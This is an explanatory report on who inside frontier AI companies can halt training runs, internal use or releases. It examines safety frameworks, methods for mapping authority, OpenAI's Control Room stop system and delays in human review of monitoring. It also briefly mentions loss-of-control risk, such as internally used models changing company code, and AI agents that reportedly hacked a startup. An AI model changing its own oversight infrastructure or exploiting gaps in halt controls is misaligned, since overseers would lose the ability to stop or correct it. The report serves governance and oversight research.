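# Who can halt training or release inside a frontier AI company: what public evidence shows

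## What does it mean to be able to stop a training run or a launch?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It trains a model for months on large clusters of specialised chips, tests it, and then releases it to customers. Someone in the company could halt this process at several points, for example because a test has revealed a dangerous capability or because the security around the model is too weak. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training during 2026. Outsiders usually learn of a halt from an announcement or a leak, and seldom learn who decided on it or who could have prevented it.

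Safety frameworks, system cards and board committees come up repeatedly in the evidence on who can stop a training run or a launch. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A board committee is a small group of directors to whom the full board has delegated one area of oversight, such as safety.

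### Points at which a company can stop a model

Stopping a large training run is cheapest before it begins. Pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous body of data, is the longest and most expensive stage of the work, according to UA.News in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had caused the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026). The halt did not extend to smaller-scale research, which continued, UA.News noted.

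During a training run, engineers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, at intervals. Checkpoints make a halt less drastic because engineers can resume from the last one, losing only the work done since then and the money spent on idle chips. Staff can also test a checkpoint. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they typically provide for tests during training as well as before and after deployment.

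Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens the behavior that led to success. During this stage, the model often runs code and uses tools, so the training run can do harm long before anyone plans a launch.

Next, staff start using the model for their own coding and research, often with no public sign. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) singles out this internal use because the model may be able to change the company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test its successors. In November, Anthropic introduced an experimental wait at this point. Business Standard reported that for 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones.

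Companies commonly release a model in two steps, first to a few chosen customers or testers and then to everybody. A training run continues until someone stops it, but if a launch needs someone's sign-off, that person can block it by doing nothing. After release, a company can still withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers by cutting off access. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies other people hold.

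A company that promises to stop at one of these points has not necessarily promised to stop at the others. METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Naver, Amazon and xAI had only the deployment conditions, while Magic and NVIDIA had only the development conditions. The count is out of date because Anthropic, which had both, withdrew its binding promise to pause development when safeguards lag behind in February 2026, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 recounted in *谁能“叫停”Anthropic？* ("Who can halt Anthropic?").

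### Five powers

Being able to stop a training run or launch can mean any of five things: recommending a halt, deciding on it, overruling that decision, carrying out the halt on the computing cluster, and permitting a restart. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems share research work, states the general principle that authority applies to a particular action, so the right to recommend something does not include the right to approve or stop it. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) similarly separate proposal, approval, command, veto and execution in high-risk automated systems. Their paper is a preprint from a security company, has not been peer reviewed, and concerns machinery, but the distinctions apply well enough to a company.

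Larkfield, a hypothetical AI developer, is two-thirds of the way through training a model. The latest checkpoint scores far above the level at which Larkfield's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards, so Joan, who runs the safety tests, recommends a halt. Peter, the head of research, has the authority to stop the run and decides to do so. He tells Alice, the chief executive, who could overrule him and has promised customers a launch date, but she lets the decision stand. Tom, the engineer on duty, ends the job. Under Larkfield's rules, the run may restart only if Ruth, who chairs the board's safety committee, agrees.

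Joan cannot stop a training run at Larkfield herself. She has to reach Peter, and if he ignores his phone until Monday, the run continues all weekend. Peter can stop it unless Alice objects. Tom has no authority to decide, but he has the login, and nobody could prevent him from ending the job on his own. If he did, the decision would pass from Alice to Ruth, because restarting the run requires Ruth's consent.

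Wu and colleagues make this precise by calling a group of actors sufficient for an outcome if its members can bring it about without needing a decision from anyone outside the group, and minimal if no smaller part of the group would be sufficient. For the outcome "the job stops tonight", Tom alone is a minimal sufficient group. For "the run is still stopped on Monday", the minimal sufficient group is Tom and Ruth, because he ends the job and she withholds her consent to a restart. Neither group includes Peter, who has the right to decide on a halt, or Alice, who could overrule him. The Monday result holds only if Tom's colleagues would refuse to restart the job without Ruth's agreement. Wu and colleagues warn against hidden assumptions of this kind, in which an analyst treats somebody's free choice as a given.

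Halt authority, in the strict sense, is the power to stop training, internal use or release without anyone else's consent. A company may have nobody with this authority, even if it regularly halts runs. Every company does have a control chain, which is the ordered set of people and bodies that can propose, decide, overrule or carry out a halt, together with the information each receives.

Software can be part of the process that stops a run. OpenAI has built a central system, Control Room, that can end a research job anywhere on its infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision, The Insider reported in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Another model monitors each frontier training run and can trigger the stop itself, so in some cases no human makes the decision. If Control Room fails, the models it governs stop until it recovers.

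How long a halt lasts depends on the conditions for restarting. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI postponed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and went ahead in late August after setting new standards for security and isolation, 华尔街见闻 reported. Amodei said Anthropic would extend its November delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. The public knows roughly what each company's condition is, but who judges whether it has been met matters at least as much, because a lenient judge can reduce a halt to a short delay.

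*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* suggests that organisations can delegate routine, reversible actions widely but should require stronger authorisation for costly or irreversible ones. By that reasoning, many people should be able to halt a training run, because engineers can resume it from a checkpoint, but few should be able to approve the publication of weights. However, idle clusters are expensive, rivals keep working during a halt, and if many people can stop a run, some may do so for poor reasons.

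### Control, formal authority and effective authority

Safety engineers have standard terms for these relationships. In the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for analysing hazards in complex systems such as aircraft, a controller is a person, body or machine that makes purposeful decisions about a controlled process. The controller influences the process through control actions and learns about it through feedback. Feedback shapes the controller's beliefs about the state of the process, and the controller bases its decisions on those beliefs even when they are wrong. At Larkfield, the training run is the controlled process, Peter is a controller, the stop order is a control action and Joan's test result is feedback. A diagram of these relationships shows who can send orders to whom, but it "does not assume obedience" (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

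Their scheme also lists four ways a halt can go wrong: nobody orders it, someone orders it when stopping does harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it ends too soon. Carlucci and colleagues worked through a case in which the stop order arrives after an AI system has done damage, either because the decision procedure took too long or because the warning sat in a queue. Control Room's 35 seconds start at the decision, so they leave out the time people need to notice a problem and agree on what to do. For comparison, Carlucci and colleagues cite a 30-minute review delay in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, which the company described in March 2026.

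How a company arranges its controllers involves a trade-off between speed and clear responsibility. Leveson and Thomas observe that if several operators can each abort an operation directly, the response is fast, but each may assume that another will act. A single chain of command makes responsibilities clearer, but it is slower and depends on every link, since an executive can't respond to a problem that a manager lower down never reports.

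Formal authority is the right to decide, as assigned by a document or law, while effective authority is the ability to make a decision hold in practice. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) attributes the gap between them to information. In its model, a superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal. With probability *E*, she learns enough to judge for herself and picks the option she prefers. If she doesn't, and the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability *e*, she approves his proposal because she might otherwise choose something worse. His proposal therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

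Suppose, for illustration, that a board informs itself properly in one case out of ten and its executives do so in nine out of ten. The executives' preference then prevails in 81 per cent of cases and the board's judgement in 10 per cent, although the board holds all the formal authority. In the remaining 9 per cent neither side knows enough, and in the model nothing happens. That means a launch doesn't go ahead but a training run already in progress continues, so ignorance at the top is more dangerous during training than just before a release. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency push real control further down the hierarchy, and a frontier developer in a race faces a lot of both.

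In the model, an informed superior always gets her way, so it leaves out disobedience. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) summarises the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the formal right to issue a command and the probability that people will obey it. A board can lack effective authority because it knows too little or because staff ignore its orders. Better reporting helps only with the first problem.

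### Who needs to know, and why no company gives a full answer

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. To check compliance and hold a company to its promises, regulators need to know who inside it makes the decisions. Amodei's proposals for federal law would go further. UA.News reports that he wants companies to assess risks before each training run, before internal use and before release, and that a regulator could ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. The regulator could then overrule the people inside the company who decide on releases.

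Investors can lose money either way, since a halt delays revenue and a reckless launch may destroy more than the delay would. OpenAI said that its pause in September 2026 hurt its competitive position, Business Standard reported. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Its founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. This arrangement led Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, to ask who gets to refuse when profit and safety conflict. The voting percentages alone are not enough to answer that, since a shareholder vote is a slow way to stop a training run.

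Who can stop a training run matters personally to staff. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a call for a mechanism that could slow frontier development, according to 华尔街见闻. An employee who knows which colleague can stop a run can raise a worry with that person before resigning over it. People outside the company don't have that option, though some of the harm from a bad decision would fall on them.

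No frontier developer publishes a list of who holds each of the five powers at each stage. Carlucci and colleagues combined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other company documents and current law to describe one generic developer, and found no named holder of the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a model's use. They found a role that can temporarily widen internal use before a full audit, but no counterpart that can narrow it. Because their developer is a composite, a particular company may do better, and the missing roles may well exist without any public mention. Individual frameworks can also be vague. Meta's, as METR quoted it in 2025, pledges that "we will stop development" if a critical risk proves impossible to mitigate, but "we" doesn't identify who at the company would make that decision.

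Security explains some of the companies' silence. Carlucci and colleagues advise against publishing full details of monitoring coverage and response times. They would give summaries to the public and the complete data to a designated auditor. That argument hardly applies to the job title of the person who decides. Companies may also have self-interested reasons for withholding it, since a named decision-maker can be sued and a written procedure limits what executives can do in an unforeseen situation.

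Analysts use public evidence to reconstruct a company's chain of control as an authority map. These maps can capture formal authority fairly well, but effective authority is harder to identify. Even people inside the company may discover who has it only when one of them orders a halt that another does not want.

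## How do analysts turn public documents into a map of who decides?

To build an authority map, an analyst collects the documents in which a company describes its decisions, judges how far to trust each one, and enters every power they mention as a row in a table. Each row names the controller who holds the power, the action the controller can take, the process that action affects, and the feedback that keeps the controller informed. If no source supplies an entry, the analyst records the gap. Finally, the analyst checks the rows against other evidence, such as press reports or what the company did when it delayed a model.

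In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues used this approach to look for who holds the authority to pause a model's use, and found no one. Their method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, comes from a 2015 MIT thesis by Cody Fleming. Engineers use it to find gaps in the plan for a system before anybody builds it. This plan, called a concept of operations, sets out who controls what and how the controllers know what is happening. Frontier developers don't publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic developer.

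The method is related to the hazard analysis in the *STPA Handbook*, which has produced useful results when analysts could look inside the system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. Fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Analysts mapping an AI company from outside have only documents, most of which the company wrote.

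### Collecting and grading the sources

Carlucci and colleagues sort their sources into four tiers. Tier 1 is what companies publish about themselves: safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards. Tier 2 is enacted law, mainly California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act. The researchers leave out bills, which aren't yet binding. Tier 3 is research on how monitoring and oversight work in practice, and tier 4 is investigative reporting, whistleblowers' accounts and similar disclosures. They build the map from only the first two tiers, then test it against the other two.

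A company's policy ranks first because it is the best evidence of what the company says it intends. The tiers don't measure truthfulness, and a whistleblower ranks last even if she witnessed the decision. Tier 1 also groups policies, which describe what should happen, with system cards, which give the company's account of what did happen. This is sensible enough for mapping formal authority, but to map effective authority, the analyst also has to judge how believable each statement is.

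Intelligence services grade reports with the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence devised and NATO forces still use. Each report gets a letter for the reliability of its source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the credibility of its claim, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for judging, which is different from a bad grade. Analysts grade the source and the claim separately because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true.

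In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An analyst might grade the newspaper's report B3, meaning a usually reliable source and a possibly true claim. OpenAI knows the facts better than any reporter but has an interest in how they are presented, so its denial might get a lower source grade, C3. Both accounts could be partly right if, for example, the company moved most of the staff and kept the team's name. The map should include both until evidence settles the matter, because averaging them would produce a claim nobody has made.

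Many news stories in November 2026 described Control Room, OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs, but they all rest on the company's own post, *Control Room*, so their agreement adds little confirmation. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system. Even ten such stories would justify a score no better than 2 or 3 for the claim that the system works.

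### Turning sentences into rows

In the first of two passes, Carlucci and colleagues build the table from tiers 1 and 2 alone and give each entry one of three labels. An entry is "stated explicitly" if a source specifies it, and "stated implicitly" if it follows from something a source specifies. For example, an order to stop a model implies that someone learns there is a reason to stop it. An entry is "absent" if the plan makes no sense without it but no source supplies it. An absent actor or information channel is an absence finding, and the analyst must not fill it with a plausible guess.

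The grammar of a sentence often shows that a document leaves out who decides. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The proposal names an action (holding the run back) and a process (the run), but no controller. By November the company had gone further. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), it now requires an approved safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Raj does not name the approver, who could stop a job by withholding approval.

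The finished model has 21 rows and 15 controllers. Five controllers are AI systems that monitor or review other AI systems, four are infrastructure such as access controls, and six are human roles, from code reviewers to an executive-level safety officer. Carlucci and colleagues used the model to identify about 50 places where the published plan is incomplete or inconsistent. Public documents gave fairly detailed accounts of monitoring and access, but much less detail about who sets the policies that the monitors enforce.

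Four actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model's use
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Senate Bill 53 requires large developers in California to assess risks and report incidents, so someone at each one presumably does both. It is less safe to assume that anyone has the power to pause, because the analysts base that part of their model on company statements and cite no law requiring anyone to hold that power.

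Three rows from the model, slightly condensed, bear directly on halts:

| Row | Controller | Action | Process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-19 | Executive-level safety officer | Authorise or restrict capability levels, training intensity and deployment scope | Governance decisions | Absent |
| T-20 | Executive-level safety officer | Authorise temporary internal deployment before a full audit | Decision to deploy | Absent |
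| T-21 | Absent | Pause, restrict or reroute use if confidence in the model drops | Deployment already authorised | Absent |

The last column matters as much as the second. In two of these rows, the safety officer has the right to decide, but the sources don't specify what information reaches the officer. They therefore establish what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but not real authority.

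Carlucci and colleagues assume that a practice is present if the whole industry follows it, even if no document mentions it, and they record absences only on questions of governance. Otherwise their table would fill up with trivial omissions. Where to draw this line is a matter of judgement, and it affects findings about who can halt training or release. An on-call engineer's ability to end a job may be so ordinary that nobody writes it down, so one analyst would assume it exists while another would record it as missing.

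### What goes wrong when analysts pool several companies

Row T-19 gives the safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" several things, including deployment scope. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that a named role can widen deployment but none can narrow it. A narrower version of the claim holds if T-19 covers decisions made in advance and T-21 covers changes after deployment has begun, which is how the table describes the process in T-21. On that reading, the sources name someone who can set a low limit beforehand, but nobody who can pull a model back once staff are using it. This is still useful to know, but less striking than the claim in the paper's main text.

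Pooling also left the chief executive out of the generic model's 15 controllers. The board is missing too, although the concept of operations mentions board oversight. OpenAI's framework gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, so anyone who used the generic model as a map of OpenAI would miss the person with the most formal authority over releases.

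Analysts can also make the opposite error, combining evidence from different companies into a control chain that no company has been shown to have. The generic safety officer resembles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive charged with carrying out that company's safety framework, while the 30-minute delay before human review comes from OpenAI's account of its own monitoring. Treating the two as parts of one chain can hide a gap in the evidence about Anthropic by filling it with evidence about OpenAI.

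Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They present the generic developer as an illustration of the method, and say that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures. They also used a language model to help parse the concept of operations and check the source material, and reviewed its output by hand. They don't measure how much the other maps would differ. Two teams could code the same documents separately and compare their rows to see whether the missing pause authority reflects the documents themselves or how the analysts read them.

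There is some evidence that that gap was not created by pooling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies one at a time, and one framework's promise to "pause development when necessary" earned only 25 per cent on the relevant criterion because it specified neither a precise trigger nor a process for pausing. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of the power to interrupt AI agents, examines four corporate frameworks and describes one that allows for withholding deployment but has no provision for a model already running. The two studies used different methods and both found companies vague about how a halt would happen, though neither shows that every company has the gap.

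### Position, reputation and decisions

Political scientists had much the same problem in the 1950s, when they argued about who ran American cities. The easiest method was to look at who held the top offices. C. Wright Mills relied heavily on this method in *The Power Elite* (1956), and analysts use it too when they list the powers that a safety framework assigns. It takes little work and anyone can check the results, but it shows only who has formal authority. Analysts have to assume that those people actually make the decisions.

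*Community Power Structure* (1953), Floyd Hunter's study of Atlanta, relied instead on people's opinions about who had power. Hunter compiled lists of prominent residents, had a panel of judges pick the most influential, and interviewed those they picked about who could get things done. This method can reveal someone with no title whom everybody obeys. But a reputation for power may be wrong or out of date, or it may be a product of the question, since people asked to name the powerful will usually name somebody. An analyst applying the method to an AI company would ask current and former staff whom they would call if they wanted a training run stopped.

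Robert Dahl objected that holding an office or having a reputation for power doesn't show that someone prevailed over anyone else. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he traced actual decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and recorded whose proposals succeeded and who blocked other people's. Mostly different people prevailed in each area. An AI company may well be similar, with one person deciding on releases and another on training runs, which is a good reason to put the two kinds of decision in separate rows.

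Observed decisions don't show every use of power either. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people also exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up. A researcher who expects a refusal may never propose a halt, which leaves analysts no decision to trace.

Even when a halt is public, an analyst can be wrong about who ordered it. When OpenAI held back training in August 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, a vice president, as saying that work would stop for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. Her statement doesn't establish whether she decided on the halt, recommended it, or was only told about it.

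### Testing a row

In their second pass, Carlucci and colleagues compare the requirements from the first pass with the evidence in tiers 3 and 4. They mark a requirement "evidenced" if the evidence supports it, "violated" if the evidence contradicts it, and "unknown" if there is too little evidence to tell. Each unknown then becomes a request for disclosure. The three verdicts are a sound idea, but the paper's main text doesn't report how many requirements received each one, so its headline findings cover what companies have written and not whether the written controls work.

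Three verdicts are also rather coarse, because evidence varies greatly in strength. Process tracing, a set of methods for working out the causes of a single event, allows finer distinctions. Stephen Van Evera set out its main tests in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), and David Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) made them widely known. In a hoop test, analysts look for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the hypothesis were true. Failing to find it seriously weakens the hypothesis, while finding it only means the hypothesis has not been ruled out. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that would hardly ever exist unless the hypothesis were true. Finding it comes close to proving the hypothesis, but not finding it proves little.

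Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Peter, head of research at the hypothetical Larkfield, really decides on halts. A hoop test is whether Peter knew about the alarming test result before the run stopped. If he didn't, somebody else made the decision. A smoking gun would be a message in which Alice, chief executive, tells him to keep the run going, followed by logs showing that he refused and the run stayed stopped.

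Likelihood ratios express the same idea in numbers. The analyst estimates how probable the evidence *E* is if the hypothesis *H* is true and how probable it is if *H* is false, and multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 per cent probability that Peter decides on halts, and thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that he knew in advance if he does decide and a 50 per cent chance if he doesn't. Learning that he knew multiplies the odds by 1.9 and raises the probability to about 66 per cent. Learning that he didn't know multiplies the odds by 0.1 and lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. For the smoking gun, suppose the chance of finding such a message is 20 per cent if Peter decides and 1 per cent if he doesn't. Finding it multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability from 50 to about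 95 per cent, while searching without finding it lowers the probability only to about 45 per cent.

Writing down a likelihood ratio forces the analyst to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false, a question people tend to skip. The probabilities in the ratio are still guesses. Analysts should multiply ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent, which two statements from the same press office are not.

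### One sentence from OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the company's leadership responsible for "making deployment go/no-go decisions, informed by SAG's recommendations". It defines leadership as "the CEO or a person designated by them". The SAG, or Safety Advisory Group, is an internal group of leaders that recommends safeguards.

The sentence needs two grades because it supports two claims. It is an A1 as evidence that OpenAI's rules assigned this decision to the chief executive in April 2025, since the company is the authority on its own rules and anyone can read them. It is closer to a C3 as evidence that the chief executive makes the decision in practice. The row also needs a date because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. An analyst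 should extract the row again from any later version.

| Entry | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The chief executive or a designated person | Stated explicitly |
| Action | Approve or refuse deployment | Stated explicitly |
| Process | Deployment of a model that the framework covers | Stated explicitly |
| Feedback | Recommendations from the SAG | Stated explicitly |

The row has four explicit entries but still leaves some gaps. The sentence doesn't name the designated person, if there is one, or whoever carries out a refusal. The power to withdraw a model after release is at best implicit in the "final decisions" that the framework also gives to leadership. The same appendix allows leadership to decide without the SAG's participation, so the feedback that decisions are "informed by" is optional.

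Another limit is that a table of controllers records who may say no but can easily leave the impression that somebody must. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title through affordance analysis, which examines what a text demands, encourages, allows or refuses. In those terms, the go/no-go sentence allows either refusal or approval but demands neither.

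Analysts then test the row. A reasonable hoop test is whether OpenAI's other descriptions of the process give the SAG an advisory role, as they should if the chief executive has the last word on releases. The row passes, because OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as making recommendations to leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. However, the company wrote both documents about the same policy, so the second adds almost nothing to the first.

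Newer statements add little about the controller. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, says "we now believe" the model has reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also uses "we" when describing the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company would write "we" whether the chief executive, the SAG or the board had made the decision, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The November post is relevant to the feedback entry because it says safety determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas the 2025 framework has the SAG review every deployment in its scope. The change may be loose wording, or the post may be referring to a wider set of decisions than releases. The analyst should mark that entry as doubtful until a new framework clarifies the SAG's role.

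Control Room needs a separate row because it stops research jobs, and Raj notes that OpenAI has other systems for taking down released models. It supplies part of what row T-21 lacked. A job whose authorisation is cancelled can get no further output from the model, even if the surrounding program keeps running. CIOL reports that a researcher or a monitoring system can give the instruction, while Raj mentions only the monitoring system. The means of carrying out a halt is therefore well documented, but who may order one is less certain, and the row has nothing on who could overrule the order.

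In the go/no-go row, the verdict is "evidenced" for formal authority, as of April 2025, and "unknown" for effective authority. A record of the chief executive overruling the SAG, either by refusing a release it recommended or by approving one it opposed, would be decisive evidence of effective authority if the decision stood. OpenAI would have little reason to publish such a record, so its absence should barely change the analyst's estimate.

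## Who decides, according to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety documents?

OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on a release after other people judge how dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI gives much less detail about how it would stop a training run. Anthropic divided these decisions between its chief executive and a second officer, but in 2026 it withdrew its promise to halt based on their findings.

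### From a test result to a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly adds to a known risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at either threshold, and also during development for those at Critical.

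OpenAI staff run automated tests on each covered model before release and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper research. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report, and the SAG judges whether they reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger protections. The chief executive approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the full board can reverse the decision.

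The SAG has more control over findings than over what OpenAI does about them. It has the final say on whether the framework applies to a model in unclear cases, and it approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm. The framework doesn't prevent the chief executive from releasing a model after an adverse finding, but OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasons, so the chief executive would be acting against a written record.

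The chief executive also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decision for the group. A chief executive who disliked the SAG's advice could therefore have a different group within a year. As with other decisions, the SAG recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides. Unless the board steps in, the chief executive can therefore rewrite the rules that are supposed to restrain whoever holds that job.

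### What the board lost between 2023 and 2025

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), set up almost the same process of advice, decision and possible reversal. The board's formal authority has hardly changed since then, but OpenAI has considerably changed what it promises to tell the board.

OpenAI (2023) committed to sending the directors a monthly report from its Preparedness team, which ran the tests. The SAG's chair would copy the directors in on each case that went to the chief executive. The directors would also receive documentation automatically, and the chief executive would consult them on appointments to the SAG. The 2025 version drops all these commitments and assigns no duties to the Preparedness team by name. The SSC gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports, but it has to know what to ask for.

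In Aghion and Tirole's model, a less informed board overrules fewer of the chief executive's decisions. OpenAI may still send its directors everything it used to promise, and a standing committee may follow safety more closely than a full board with a monthly report. The board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its first members. The committee's legal powers come from documents other than the framework.

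The written requirements for testing during training also became less specific. The 2023 version called for tests whenever effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had more than doubled. The 2025 version mentions tests during development but sets no interval. This matters for halts because a company can't act on a dangerous result until a test has produced it.

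OpenAI also dropped its plan to run safety drills at least once a year in favor of continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Those attempts can expose a weak safeguard, but they don't test whether the people in the control chain can reach each other at night and agree on what to do, as a drill would have.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively judged the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, partly because it takes seriously the danger from misaligned models that the company uses internally. However, the review found that the framework contains almost nothing on how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that it doesn't commit the company to much. This loose standard gives discretion to the people who apply it, first the SAG and then the chief executive.

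### Does anyone have a veto?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that the 2023 design lacked veto points, meaning people or bodies whose consent the company needs before it can go ahead. He was right about releases, and the same is true of the 2025 version. OpenAI needs only the chief executive's consent for a release. The SAG can object and the board can reverse the decision, but neither has to agree beforehand.

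Giving more people a veto stops more dangerous releases, but also more safe ones. Suppose each person with a veto decides independently, with a 60 per cent chance of recognising and blocking a dangerous release and a 10 per cent chance of blocking a safe one by mistake. With one such person, 40 per cent of dangerous releases get through and 10 per cent of safe releases are blocked. With three, 6.4 per cent of dangerous releases get through (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) and about 27 per cent of safe releases are blocked.

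The result of that calculation depends mostly on the SAG being independent of the chief executive. A SAG that always agreed with the chief executive would add no protection even with a formal veto, and a group whose members need the chief executive's approval to be reappointed is not very independent. Giving the SAG a veto without changing who appoints it would therefore add less protection than calculated.

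OpenAI deliberately denied the SAG a veto. Both versions state that the group has no ability to "filibuster", because the chief executive can decide without it. Waiting for a committee could delay an urgent halt, which is a decent reason to let the chief executive stop something alone, but not to let them release something alone. OpenAI could have required the SAG's agreement only for releases. Neither version distinguishes between halts and releases, so Mowshowitz's objection seems to me to hold even against this argument, which is the best reply to it.

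A training run needs someone's approval only if the company requires it. OpenAI's safety-case requirement, which Raj reported, is a step toward requiring approval, because it gives the unnamed approver something close to a veto over research jobs in which a model acts as an agent.

### "Halt further development"

The 2025 framework's instruction for models at the Critical threshold is much stronger than anything it contains on releases. OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The instruction appears in a table of thresholds, next to the definition of each Critical ability, and has no grammatical subject, so it doesn't specify who at OpenAI would order the halt.

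The SAG determines whether a model has crossed the Critical threshold, as it does for High. But the framework is built around deployments, and a half-trained model may not count as one. OpenAI commits to selecting a checkpoint to assess during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, but it doesn't name who selects it. The SAG can ask for deeper tests once automated tests suggest that a model is near Critical, so it depends on someone having run the automated tests first.

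The framework doesn't explicitly specify who can order a halt. The chief executive makes "all final decisions", which presumably include this one, so an analyst would label the controller "stated implicitly". The framework doesn't mention the engineers who would end the training job. The board could reverse a refusal to halt if it found out in time.

Under the clause, OpenAI can restart once it has *specified* adequate safeguards. Read literally, this requires it to write a standard but not necessarily to meet it. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is in development, so the sensible reading is that OpenAI must stop until a standard exists and then continue only under safeguards that meet it. The SAG assesses safeguards for deployments, but it is not clear who would approve the new standard or certify that a training run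 meets it.

The 2023 version was clearer about restarting. A model could undergo further development only if its risk after mitigation was High or lower, so the mitigations had to exist and work. This rule also applied when OpenAI forecast that a model would reach Critical, and it exempted work that made the model safer. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz reads Critical more strictly than either version, as the level at which a developer should stop training and ideally go back to an earlier checkpoint.

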